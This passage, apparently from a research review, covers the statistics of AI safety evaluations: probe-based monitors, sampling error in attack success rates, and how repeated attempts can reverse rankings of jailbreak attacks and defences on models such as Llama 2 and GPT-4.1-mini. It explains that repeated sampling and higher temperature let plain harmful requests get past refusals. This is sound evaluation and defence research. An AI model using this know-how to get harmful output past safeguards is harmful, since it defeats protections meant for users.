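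Their baseline was a plain question: they asked the model whether the passage contained, say, violence, and compared how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" or "No". This baseline learns nothing from the labelled data, so its curve is flat. They compared it with three kinds of probe:

- A plain probe reads the activations at the end of the passage.
- A prompted probe does the same after the model has also read a question about the passage.
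- A sparse-autoencoder probe first translates the activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

The table shows how the order changed with training size. Its first three rows come from Tillman and Mossing, and the last from a second study, described below.

| Comparison | With few training examples | With many training examples | Does the order reverse? |
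|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question and probes | The question is hard to beat | All three kinds of probe can overtake it | Yes |
| Prompted probe and plain probe | Prompted probe leads clearly | Prompted probe leads by less | No, the lead shrinks |
| Prompted probe and sparse-autoencoder probe | Prompted probe usually leads | About level | No, the lead shrinks |
| Standard probes, with and without sparse-autoencoder probes added | No average gain from adding them | No average gain from adding them | No |

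The first row is a real reversal for a safety intervention, and it resembles the forecasting case. This kind of reversal is also the easiest to produce, because a trained probe starts near guessing when it has almost no examples, while the question already works. The curves have to cross if the probe becomes the better monitor, so the useful finding is the number of examples at which they cross.

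The crossing point depends heavily on how good the baseline is. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the baseline's question and didn't let the model reason before answering, so they think they probably underestimated the baseline's performance. A better baseline would move the crossing to a larger number of examples or remove it. Models have also improved a lot since 2025, which may help the baseline more than the probe.

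AUROC averages over all alarm thresholds, but a company that monitors millions of conversations can tolerate only a very low rate of false alarms. Two monitors' learning curves could cross at one training size when scored by AUROC and at another when scored by the share of harmful messages caught at that low rate, so a developer should plot the score that matches the planned use.

Labelled examples can also go in the prompt, where the model reads them before judging the passage. Tillman and Mossing tried between 1 and 32 examples and found no benefit. For harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the monitor worse, although more labelled data of the same kind improved another monitor. They suggest that the long passages may have overloaded the model, and that better-written prompts might change the result.

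### A reversal that did not appear

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse-autoencoder probes outperform ordinary probes when data are scarce, even if ordinary probes catch up with more data. Theory suggests they should, because if a sparse autoencoder really separates a model's activations into concepts, a probe should need only a few of its features to recognise a new category.

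They trained probes on 113 datasets at 20 sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. At each size, a simulated user chose the standard method that looked best on validation data. Adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the options didn't improve the average performance of the chosen method at any size. Where data were plentiful, the user chose a sparse-autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

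This is good evidence against a general advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes at small sample sizes, because the comparison covered many datasets and included strong alternatives. It is weaker evidence about particular pairs of methods, because it measured whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the available methods helps. A sparse-autoencoder probe could outperform one of those methods at 20 examples and do worse than it at 1,000 without changing the result. Averages over datasets can also hide crossings in opposite directions. Most of the tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball, had little to do with safety.

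Tillman and Mossing found sparse-autoencoder probes more useful than Kantamneni and colleagues did, but the number of examples may not explain the difference. Tillman and Mossing combined the features from every word of a passage, which they found was crucial, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last word in their main comparison. Two studies can disagree about a ranking because they built the method differently, even if their training sizes overlap.

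### Which examples count

The total sample size n also doesn't show how many examples of each kind the training set contains. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports useful probes from very few examples of the target behaviour, provided that ordinary examples are abundant. These are the conditions a developer faces with millions of harmless conversations and only a few confirmed attacks. A probe trained on 10 attacks and 10,000 harmless messages has n = 10,010, but its learning curve might depend much more on the number of attacks than on the number of harmless messages.

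The off-policy test in that study used examples that did not come from the monitored model. The task was spam detection, which is easy for modern language models, and the researchers caution that the result may not extend to subtle or unfamiliar misbehaviour. They also had a language model write extra positive examples and found that some were nearly copies of each other, so a training set can grow tenfold with little new information. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) makes the related claim that the amount of synthetic data a probe needs depends on coverage, not on how hard the task is.

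*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) tests more complex probes, which combine information from many words and layers, but its smallest training set had 7,000 examples. The paper says the minimum training size "remains unclear", especially for the versions with the most parameters. In theory, those versions should do worst on small samples, so a ranking at 7,000 examples can't determine which probe to use for a new attack with 50 known cases.

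Safety fine-tuning, which further trains the model itself, is even harder to judge. Neither of the two large probe studies included it or trained separate models as rival harm classifiers, so they can't show whether the rankings of such methods change as training data grow. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation, matched or slightly beat their best monitors. That model was trained on a different and larger dataset, so its result could reflect the method, the extra examples or both.

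## When is a reversed ranking only chance?

When an evaluator adds test prompts from the same population, the true attack success rates (ASRs) stay the same, so any reversal in the ranking is due to chance. The evaluator can estimate the probability of such a reversal in advance, unlike the probability that two learning curves will cross.

### An average has no learning curve

With one attempt per prompt, a measured ASR is an average of ones and zeros. If the evaluator draws m prompts at random from the population of interest, then:

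expected measured ASR = true ASR

standard deviation = √(ASR × (1 − ASR) ÷ m)

The first line does not contain m, so only the spread shrinks as the test grows. If a defence has a true ASR of 20%, the standard deviation is 5.7 percentage points with 50 prompts, 2.8 with 200 and 0.6 with 5,000. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many prompts.

A plot of measured results against m can still look like a learning curve. Suppose Defence A's true advantage over Defence B is 10 points, but the first prompts happen to suit A. The evaluator measures a lead of 16 points after 50 prompts, 13 after 100 and 10 after 200. A line through these leads falls 3 points each time the number of prompts doubles and reaches zero at about 2,000 prompts. Extrapolating it would predict a reversal, but the decline is noise and the lead will settle near 10 points. The plot's smoothness isn't evidence of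 a real trend, because each point includes all the earlier prompts and a running average changes gradually.

When an evaluator picks the defence with the lowest measured ASR, that ASR tends to be higher in larger samples. Suppose ten defences all have a true ASR of 20%. The lowest measured ASR among them will average about 12% on 50 prompts and about 19% on 5,000. An evaluator who retests the winner of a small evaluation should therefore expect a worse result the second time, even though the defence has not changed.

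### The probability of a wrong order

Suppose the evaluator tests A and B on separate random samples of m prompts each. Their true ASRs are a and b, and B's is higher by a gap d. The measured gap averages d, and because the samples are independent, their variances add:

standard deviation of the gap = √([a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ m)

Unless m is very small, the measured gap roughly follows a normal distribution. The test gives the wrong order when the gap comes out below zero:

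probability of a wrong order ≈ Φ(−d ÷ standard deviation)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With true ASRs of 20% and 30% and 50 prompts each, the standard deviation of the measured gap is √(0.37 ÷ 50), or 8.6 points. The true gap of 10 points is 1.16 standard deviations, so the probability of a wrong order is about 12%. The formula counts half of all ties as errors. B ranks ahead in about 10% of such tests, and another 5% end in a tie.

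| Test prompts per defence | Wrong order, true ASRs 20% and 30% | Wrong order, true ASRs 20% and 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 40% |
| 200 | 1% | 31% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 22% |
| 2,000 | practically never | 6% |

The size of the gap affects reliability more than anything else in this table. A gap one fifth as large needs about 25 times as many prompts for the same reliability. With true ASRs of 20% and 22%, a test on 50 prompts ranks the two correctly only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

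### Testing both defences on the same prompts

Testing two defences on separate samples of requests wastes information. Some requests are hard for any defence to stop, and if both defences face the same requests, that shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an early guide to the statistics of language model evaluations, recommends analysing the difference on each question.

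Suppose 15% of requests get past both defences, 5% get past only A and 15% get past only B. The ASRs are again 20% and 30%, but the variance per prompt falls from 0.37 to 0.19. With 50 prompts, the probability of a wrong order falls from 12% to about 5%.

Only the requests on which the defences differ affect the order. In the opening example, 10 of the same 50 requests got past A and 15 got past B. For example, 8 might have got past only B and 3 only A. If each of those 11 requests had been equally likely to get past A alone or B alone, a split at least that uneven would occur in 23% of tests, according to the exact McNemar test. The strongest evidence of a difference would come from five requests getting past only B and none getting past only A, but even then the figure is 6%, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% threshold however the requests overlap.

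Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at that threshold, an evaluator needs this many prompts:

m = 7.85 × variance per prompt ÷ gap²

Detecting the difference between ASRs of 20% and 30% takes about 290 prompts per defence on separate samples and 150 on shared ones. For 20% and 22%, it takes about 6,500 on separate samples and, if the correlation between the defences is similar, 3,300 on shared ones. Miller's example gives 969 questions to detect a gap of 3 points, but it uses a variance of 1/9 where the stated assumptions give 1/12. The corrected number is about 730.

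### Related prompts count for less

All of these figures assume independent prompts. Safety tests often include several rewordings of one request, or many requests built on one template, and a defence that fails on one version will probably fail on the others. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 when prompts from the same source have nothing in common and 1 when they always give the same result. With v prompts from each source, the variance of the ASR grows by a factor called the design effect:

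design effect = 1 + (v − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much the average score on 100 maths problems varies when problems share templates. Its standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The standard 95% confidence intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

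The correlation (ρ) between variants of one maths template was about 0.74, while ρ between coding tasks from the same software project was typically 0.037. Safety prompts could fall anywhere in this range, although rewordings of a single request look more like the maths templates. Suppose an evaluator's 50 prompts are 10 requests in five wordings each. In the example with true ASRs of 20% and 30% on separate samples, the probability of ranking the two interventions in the wrong order rises from 12% to 28% if ρ is 0.74, but only to 14% if ρ is 0.037.

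Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions and were up to three times as large as ordinary ones on a reading test. They work poorly when a test has few sources. With ten maths templates, 95% intervals from Qiu's equivalent resampling method contained the true score 85% of the time. They never did when every coding task came from one project, because a single source gives no information about how sources differ. Qiu therefore estimates ρ from earlier results. On the coding benchmark, the published results of ten earlier systems predicted the typical increase in spread for new ones to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

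### Error bars for small tests

If a defence stops all 50 requests, its measured ASR is zero, and the standard deviation formula also gives zero, as if the result were certain. The evaluator can instead calculate an upper limit on the true ASR. If the true ASR is q, the chance that all 50 requests fail is (1 − q)^50. That chance drops to 5% when q is 5.8%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the true ASR is below about 6%. For m requests with no successes, the upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ m, so a limit of 1% requires about 300 requests.

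When attack success rates (ASRs) are near zero, rankings from small tests are therefore mostly luck. A defence with a true ASR of 2% blocks all 50 prompts in a test 36% of the time, and would then rank above an equally good defence that happened to let one through.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not use the normal approximation for error bars with fewer than a few hundred questions. Miller had recommended it for general use. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals based on it that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the test's own results, were also too narrow. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. In the opening example, the Wilson intervals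 run from 11% to 33% for Defence A and from 19% to 44% for Defence B.

They also recommend reporting the probability that one system is better than the other. The calculation starts by treating every possible ASR as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 10 and 15 successes out of 50, a calculation that ignores the pairing gives a probability of about 87% that A is better. That figure depends on the starting assumption, under which large differences between defences are quite likely. An evaluator who knows that rival defences usually perform about the same should be less than 87% confident.

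NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov. The draft was open for comment until March 2026. In a separate report, NIST analysed 22 language models with mixed models, a statistical method that estimates both how hard each question is and how well each system performs. This method gave more efficient estimates of uncertainty than plain averages, though NIST notes that the statistical model must be well specified.

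### Two rankings from the same 200 prompts

The clearest case of an unstable ranking of safety interventions comes from November 2026. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, refuse more harmful requests. They compared the original model with three retrained versions:

- GRPO has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.
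- ES (evolution strategies) makes random changes to the model's weights and moves towards the changes that score well.
- ESPG is ES with a penalty that keeps the weights close to their starting values.

They tested all four models on 200 harmful requests, and a judge model marked each response safe or unsafe. At first each model gave one response per request with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. They ran this test twice with the same weights, requests and recorded settings. A third test later used eight responses per request and some randomness in word choice.

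| Model | Unsafe, first greedy run | Unsafe, second greedy run | Unsafe, eight responses per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0% | 10.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 10.0% | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| ES | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| ESPG | 5.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% |

GRPO ranked third in the first run and first in the second, and its difference from the original model went from +3.0 points to −5.5. (The second column shows the majority of five judgments per response, which makes the difference −4.5.) A team that had done only the second run would have found an improvement of about two standard errors and could have reported that GRPO made the model safer. With eight responses per request, the difference was −0.2 points (95% interval: −1.9 to +1.6).

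The choice of prompts can't explain the reversal, because both runs used the same 200. Judge error also played little part, because when Latif and colleagues had the judge mark the second run's responses five times, 98.7% of the verdicts were unanimous. The responses themselves changed, and at most one in 100 was identical in both runs. Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the response then differs too. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware as a source of randomness in evaluations.

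Even so, 8.5 points is a large swing. If the responses in the two runs were independent, the swing would have a standard deviation of at most about 3.9 points, and chance would produce one this large only about 3% of the time. But four models give six pairs to compare, and readers tend to notice the pair that changed most. The chance that at least one of the six would swing this much is higher than 3%. The runs may still have differed in some unrecorded way.

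Averaging several responses reduces only part of the noise. For one model:

variance of the measured ASR = [variance of p between prompts + average of p(1 − p) ÷ k] ÷ m

Here p is the chance that one response to a given prompt is unsafe, and k is the number of responses averaged. Raising k shrinks the second term but not the first, which reflects the choice of prompts. Latif and colleagues accounted for the first term by resampling whole prompts, keeping all the models' responses to each prompt together, so their interval also reflects the precision gained from pairing.

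The third test changed the number of responses and also replaced greedy decoding with sampling that had some randomness. With greedy decoding, VibeThinker often repeats itself until it runs out of space and never gives a final answer. In the second run, the original model answered 145 of the 200 requests and ES answered 173, so ES may have looked worst partly because it finished more often. In the third test, both answered about 97% of the time, and ES moved from last place to second. Part of that change may come from the new settings rather than the removal of noise.

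One ranking stayed the same in all three tests, with ESPG safer than ES by 7.0, 2.5 and 3.8 points. The interval for the last difference runs from 1.6 to 6.1. But the tests covered only one trained copy of each model, so adding prompts or responses could not show whether retraining with a different random seed would change the order.

The study also includes a rough learning curve for GRPO, with an unsafe rate of 21.3% after training on 30 prompts, 23.7% on 50 and 15.2% on 1,000. The rise from 30 to 50 could be a real effect of training set size, noise in the test or an unlucky training run. Latif and colleagues did not document matching seeds and training budgets for these runs, so it's impossible to tell from these figures which explanation is correct.

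### One response per prompt

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how reliably a single response shows how a model handles a prompt. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, at four temperatures. (Temperature sets how randomly a model chooses words, and zero means greedy decoding, where it always chooses the most likely one.) A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got responses with different labels.

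For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority of all 20 responses in 92.5% of cases. When the reference was instead five responses at a single temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

This doesn't mean that a single-response ASR is off by 7.5 points, because unlucky responses make a model look worse on some prompts and better on others, and these errors partly cancel. The majority label is also the wrong target for an ASR. If a model complies with a request 6 times out of 20, its majority label may be "refusal", but the request should count as 0.3 of a success in ASR@1. Averaging the responses preserves the occasional failures that a persistent attacker exploits, which a majority vote would erase.

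Setting the temperature to zero to get steadier results has a similar drawback. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Greedy decoding rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. One greedy answer per question then gives no more precise a score than one random answer, and repeating the greedy answer can't help.

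When new prompts are available, spreading the same number of responses over more prompts reduces noise more than collecting repeated answers to fewer prompts. In Miller's example, 50 questions with four answers each give a standard deviation of 5.0 points, while 200 questions with one answer each give 3.5.

### Which rankings hold on small tests

Some safety rankings are stable even on modest samples. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ranked five general-purpose language models on how well they flag harmful content, using seven benchmarks with about 200 items each. Hu then drew smaller samples 200 times. With 50 items per benchmark, the models kept the same order in 92% of draws, and with 100 items they kept it in every draw.

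These tests used 50 or 100 prompts from each of seven benchmarks, or 350 or 700 items in total. The smaller samples came from the same items as the full ranking, so a sample with half of those items can't differ from the full set as much as new items could. With 700 new items, the formula for a wrong order suggests that the top two models would swap in roughly 2% to 6% of tests, depending on how much their errors overlap.

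The ranking was stable mostly because the models' scores were far apart. Hu ranked the five models by macro-F1, which counts both missed harm and false alarms, and they scored 0.82, 0.79, 0.73, 0.64 and 0.44. A ranking by missed harm alone, which is closer to an ASR, would have been much less stable at the top. Gemma-2-9B missed 7.5% of harmful items and Llama-3.1-8B missed 7.7%, so even the full set of about 700 harmful items could hardly separate them. By macro-F1, Gemma came first and Llama last, because Llama also flagged 85% of the harmless items.

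In a ranking of several methods, neighbours are much more likely to swap places by chance than methods far apart. Suppose five defences have true ASRs of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and an evaluator tests each on a separate sample of 50 prompts. The chance that two neighbours swap is between 8% and 16%, depending on the pair. Across the four pairs, that averages one swap for every two evaluations of all five defences. The first and last defences practically never swap. A method in the middle can also swap with a neighbour on either side, whereas the best and worst have only one neighbour each.

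Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, found this pattern outside safety when ranking eight models by how consistently they recovered a prompt's structure. Sarkar resampled the prompts and rebuilt the ranking many times. The two lowest-ranked models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the new rankings, while the middle four kept theirs in 27% to 48%. The top two scored almost the same, 0.96 and 0.94, and each kept its place in only 68%.

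Even the first or last place in a ranking can change by chance when the next model's rate is close. In Larsen's study, the four models failed to refuse 7.5%, 18.7%, 20.7% and 21.5% of the time. If those were the true rates, separate samples of 50 prompts would put the first two in the wrong order about 5% of the time and the last two 46% of the time.

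## How can more attempts per prompt truly reverse a ranking?

Reversals caused by chance become less likely as the evaluator adds prompts. More attempts per prompt, however, can truly reverse a ranking, because they raise the true ASR of every defence that sometimes fails and can raise one defence's ASR much faster than another's. How fast a defence's ASR rises depends on how its failures are spread over the prompts, which a test with one attempt per prompt barely measures.

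### From one attempt to many

Take a single prompt on which each attempt succeeds with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the prompts gives the ASR for k attempts:

ASR@k = average over prompts of [1 − (1 − p)^k]

When k is 1, the bracket equals p, so ASR@1 is the average p, however p is spread across prompts. With more attempts, the spread affects the result. If p is 20% on every prompt, five attempts succeed at least once on 67% of prompts. If p is 100% on a fifth of the prompts and zero on the others, the average is still 20%, but ASR@5 is only 20%, because trying again never changes any result.

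For a given ASR@1, repeated attempts raise ASR@k most when every prompt is equally vulnerable, and least when the defence always fails on a few prompts and never on the rest. This is because the bracketed term rises steeply with p at first and then flattens, so evening out p across prompts raises the term's average. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) applies the inequality to the same formula in tests of mathematical ability, where a success is a solved problem.

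An evaluator who tries each prompt n times can draw the budget curve for every k up to n from that one batch. If c of the n attempts succeeded, the estimate for the prompt is:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the formula gives the share of those choices that contain at least one success. If a prompt has one success in ten attempts, its estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 50%. Putting p = 10% into the earlier formula would give 41%. This shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, again because of Jensen's inequality.

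*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such estimates are valid only if earlier attempts don't change the conditions for later ones. Real attacks can break this assumption, making the estimates too low or too high. An attacker who learns from each refusal raises p for later attempts, while a provider that suspends suspicious accounts may end the attack after a few attempts.

### Two defences that swap places

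Suppose Defence A fails on 2% of attempts at every prompt, while Defence B fails on every attempt at 10% of prompts and never on the rest. A could be a model whose refusals are slightly unreliable everywhere, and B a filter that misses one topic completely. A's ASR@k is 1 − 0.98^k, and B's is 10% at every k.

| Attempts per prompt | Defence A | Defence B | A's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
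| 1 | 2.0% | 10% | +8.0 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10% | +0.4 |
| 6 | 11.4% | 10% | −1.4 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10% | −8.3 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10% | −76.7 |

The order reverses at the sixth attempt, and no sampling error is involved.

The two curves cross where 0.98^k = 0.9, which gives k = ln 0.9 ÷ ln 0.98, or about 5.2. The crossing point depends heavily on A's failure rate. If A failed 0.2% of the time instead of 2%, the order would reverse at the 53rd attempt, and a test that stopped at 50 attempts would show A ahead throughout.

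### When the order cannot reverse

There is a condition under which no number of attempts can change the order. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, let S(t) be the share of prompts on which p is above t. If S(t) is no higher for A than for B at every threshold, A's ASR@k is no higher than B's at every k. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. The reason is visible when ASR@k is written in terms of S:

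ASR@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − t)^(k−1) · S(t) dt

The factor in front of S(t) is a weight that is never negative. If A has the lower S(t) everywhere, the weighted total must also be lower, whatever k is. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, writes the gap between two models in this form. (RLVR is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, a common way to train reasoning models.)

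A can meet the condition without being better on every prompt. Suppose that on two prompts, p is 10% and 30% under A, and 40% and 20% under B. A is worse on the second prompt. But sorted from lowest to highest, A's values (10% and 30%) are each lower than B's corresponding values (20% and 40%), so A keeps its lead at every k.

The two defences that swapped places violate the condition. Under A, every prompt has p above 1% but none has p above 50%. Under B, 10% of prompts exceed both thresholds. The two S curves cross once, at t = 2%. Liu proves that the ranking can reverse no more often than the S curves cross, so A and B swap places once and B then stays ahead. S curves that cross several times can produce several reversals, and Liu constructed examples with up to six.

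A ranking can reverse when the S curves cross, but it doesn't have to. If B always failed on only 1% of prompts, the curves would still cross at 2%, but A would be worse from the first attempt onward.

If A has the lower average p but more prompts with p above zero, the budget curves must cross, reversing the ranking. At one attempt, ASR@k is the average p. As attempts increase, it approaches the share of prompts with p above zero, because any prompt that can succeed eventually will. However, no test can establish that p is exactly zero. After 10,000 failed attempts on a prompt, the 95% upper limit on p is still about 0.03%, by the same 3 ÷ m rule that applied to tests in which every prompt failed.

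### Why rarely successful prompts decide the order

The table gives the probability that a prompt succeeds at least once, for different values of p.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

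After 100 attempts, a prompt is almost sure to succeed whether p is 10% or 90%. A defence that lowers p from 90% to 10% on some prompts therefore gets a much lower ASR@1 but almost the same ASR@100. At 1,000 attempts, even lowering p to 1% makes almost no difference. After k attempts, two defences still differ noticeably only on prompts where at least one keeps p at about 1/k or lower.

The weights in the integral shift in the same way. Every threshold has equal weight at one attempt, but at 100 attempts half of the total weight is on thresholds below 0.7%.

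Changes in this range hardly affect the average. In an example from Yang, p falls from 1% to 0.01% on a prompt, which cuts the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 92% to 2.5%. Even if this happened on every prompt, ASR@1 would fall by less than one percentage point, too little for a test on a few hundred prompts to detect reliably.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording, without any jailbreak. Their strictest judge found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request at the same temperature, it found at least one success on half of the requests. The researchers also read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. A developer who tested each request only once might have concluded that plain requests were harmless.

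*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines the low end of the distribution, including on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark. On any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k. Averaged over prompts, that chance usually shrank much more slowly, as a power of k, because there was a long tail of prompts with smaller and smaller p. Llama 3 8B lacked this tail, and its average didn't follow the power law. Two models with similar success rates at ten attempts could therefore have very different ones at a thousand.

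### The same average with different curves

Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of spread by varying decoding settings such as temperature. They gave 100 harmful requests to the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 and collected 49 responses per request under each of 49 settings, about 240,000 responses per model. One-shot ASR stayed near 20% under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

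The distributions of p explain the difference. As the temperature rose, p fell on many requests, but it rose from practically zero to a small positive value on even more. These changes roughly cancelled in the average, but the newly vulnerable requests counted for much more over 49 attempts. Suppose p is 100% on a fifth of requests and zero on the rest, and then changes to 80% on that fifth and 5% on the others. The average stays at 20%, but ASR@49 rises from 20% to about 94%.

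This is strong evidence that the same change can affect ASR@1 and ASR@49 differently. The settings were about level at one attempt and separated with more attempts, so this is not quite a reversal. The result also corrects an earlier study's conclusion that certain settings make models more vulnerable. Most of that vulnerability appeared only when the attacker could keep the best of many responses.

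### Two attacks that swap places

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* shows a true reversal between two attacks, ADV-LLM and Augmentation, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate at one attempt per request, but Augmentation had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The study collected 10,000 attempts for each of the 159 HarmBench requests, so it could measure ASR@1,000 instead of forecasting it.

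| Attempts per request | ADV-LLM | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (from the fitted distributions) | 27% | 15% |
| 200 | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 92.6% |

The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance in which requests were chosen. The gaps at one attempt and at 1,000 are each about four standard errors, even if the calculation ignores that both attacks were tested on the same requests. The order also reversed when a different judge scored the responses, with Augmentation ahead 88.6% to 72.2% at 1,000 attempts.

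The study modelled each attack's values of p with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The fitted values are α = 0.16 and β = 0.44 for ADV-LLM, and α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 for Augmentation. A smaller α means that p is close to zero on more requests. Under these fits, p is below 0.1% on about 26% of requests for ADV-LLM but on only 11% for Augmentation. As in the two-defence example, though to a lesser degree, ADV-LLM succeeds often on the requests where it works at all, while Augmentation succeeds less often on a wider range of requests.

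Against Llama-3.1-8B, the same two attacks kept their order. ADV-LLM led Augmentation by 68% to 5% at one attempt, according to the fitted distributions, and by 100% to 97.6% in the measured rates at 1,000 attempts. ADV-LLM's fitted Beta distribution has the larger α and the smaller β, which is enough to place it above Augmentation's throughout, so the no-reversal condition holds for the fitted curves. The swap on GPT-4.1-mini therefore depended on both the attacks and the model, and a red teamer couldn't have assumed that a ranking found on one model would hold on the other.

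A Beta distribution assumes every request has some chance of succeeding on each attempt, so every fitted curve eventually approaches 100%. If a filter always blocks some requests, the true curve levels off below that. The fits are therefore reliable for ranking interventions at the attempt budgets the study measured, but not for an attacker with unlimited attempts.

### When a visible crossing is not established

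Two measured budget curves can also cross by chance, since each is estimated from a limited number of prompts. Yang studied this problem in mathematics tests, where models trained with reinforcement learning often beat their original versions at one attempt but fall behind after many. Separate error bars at each number of attempts can't establish such a crossing, because neighbouring points on the curve reuse the same responses and their errors are correlated. Yang instead computed a confidence band for the whole curve of differences between the two models, and counted a crossing only if the band showed a clear lead for the trained model at one budget and a clear deficit at a larger one.

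Of nine public models tested under the usual limits on response length, only one showed a crossing, narrowly, and that result failed a correction for testing nine models. With 1,060 new problems, 128 responses to each and a longer limit, two small models showed established crossings, while two larger models showed no established deficit. For one of the small models, the trained model first fell behind somewhere between the 11th and the 61st attempt, so even a thousand prompts located the crossing only roughly.

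A small share of prompts caused the deficits. On each of two problems, the original model succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts. One of the trained models succeeded in 105 of 128 attempts on the first problem and in none on the second. Across the models Yang analysed, 2% to 3% of the problems the original could solve collapsed like the second one, and they accounted for the whole loss at large k. A 50-prompt test would contain one or two such prompts, or none.

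### When the budgets were never equal

Some reported rankings compare attacks at different values of k. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first attack had 392 responses per request, from which a scoring model picked the one most likely to count as a success, while the second had only one response per request. With 392 attempts, even a request with p at 1% succeeds at least once 98% of the time. The two scores estimate different quantities, so their order doesn't show which attack is more effective. The researchers suggest giving the second attack 392 attempts as well.

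Giving baselines fewer attempts also makes them look weak. A large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods gave each method about 50 tries per request but gave the plain requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests scored 31%, the best method scored 88%, and most of the others scored less than 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each plain request 50 times at a high temperature, the baseline rose to 83%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repeating the plain requests was evidently a much stronger baseline than trying them once.

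Even "best of 50" can mean two things. If the attacker may use a different attack variant for each request, a request counts as broken when any variant works on it. If the attacker must use one variant for all requests, the score is the attack success rate of the best single variant. When two variants each break a different half of the requests, the first measure gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

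Nguyen and colleagues reported that changing the number of responses allowed per request reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B, rewriting and DeepInception. Rewriting led by 64% to 32% when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When both were allowed up to five, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%.

This is weaker evidence for a crossing than it looks. DeepInception went from one response to five, while rewriting went from 25 to five, so the two attacks were compared at an equal number of responses only once. The same reversal could occur even if their budget curves never cross. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, which changed how it searched for prompts as well as how many it tried. Nguyen and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate these effects, and they don't claim statistical significance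 because they did not repeat the complete runs.

The number of tries could still explain most of the change. If a single search succeeds on 16% of requests, five independent searches would succeed on at most 58%. The measured rate of 64% is compatible with that limit because it comes from only 50 requests. Five independent tries at a one-shot rate of 32% would succeed on at most 85%, and DeepInception reached 66%. The case is best read as a warning about comparing methods that were given unequal numbers of tries.

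The decoding experiment and both attack reversals compare attacks or settings rather than defences, but a change of defence can also rearrange the values of p. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), for example, one defended model was slightly safer than its undefended version with a single attack template (21% versus 23%) but less safe when the attacker could pick the best of 34 (93% versus 87%).

### Which number of attempts fits which threat

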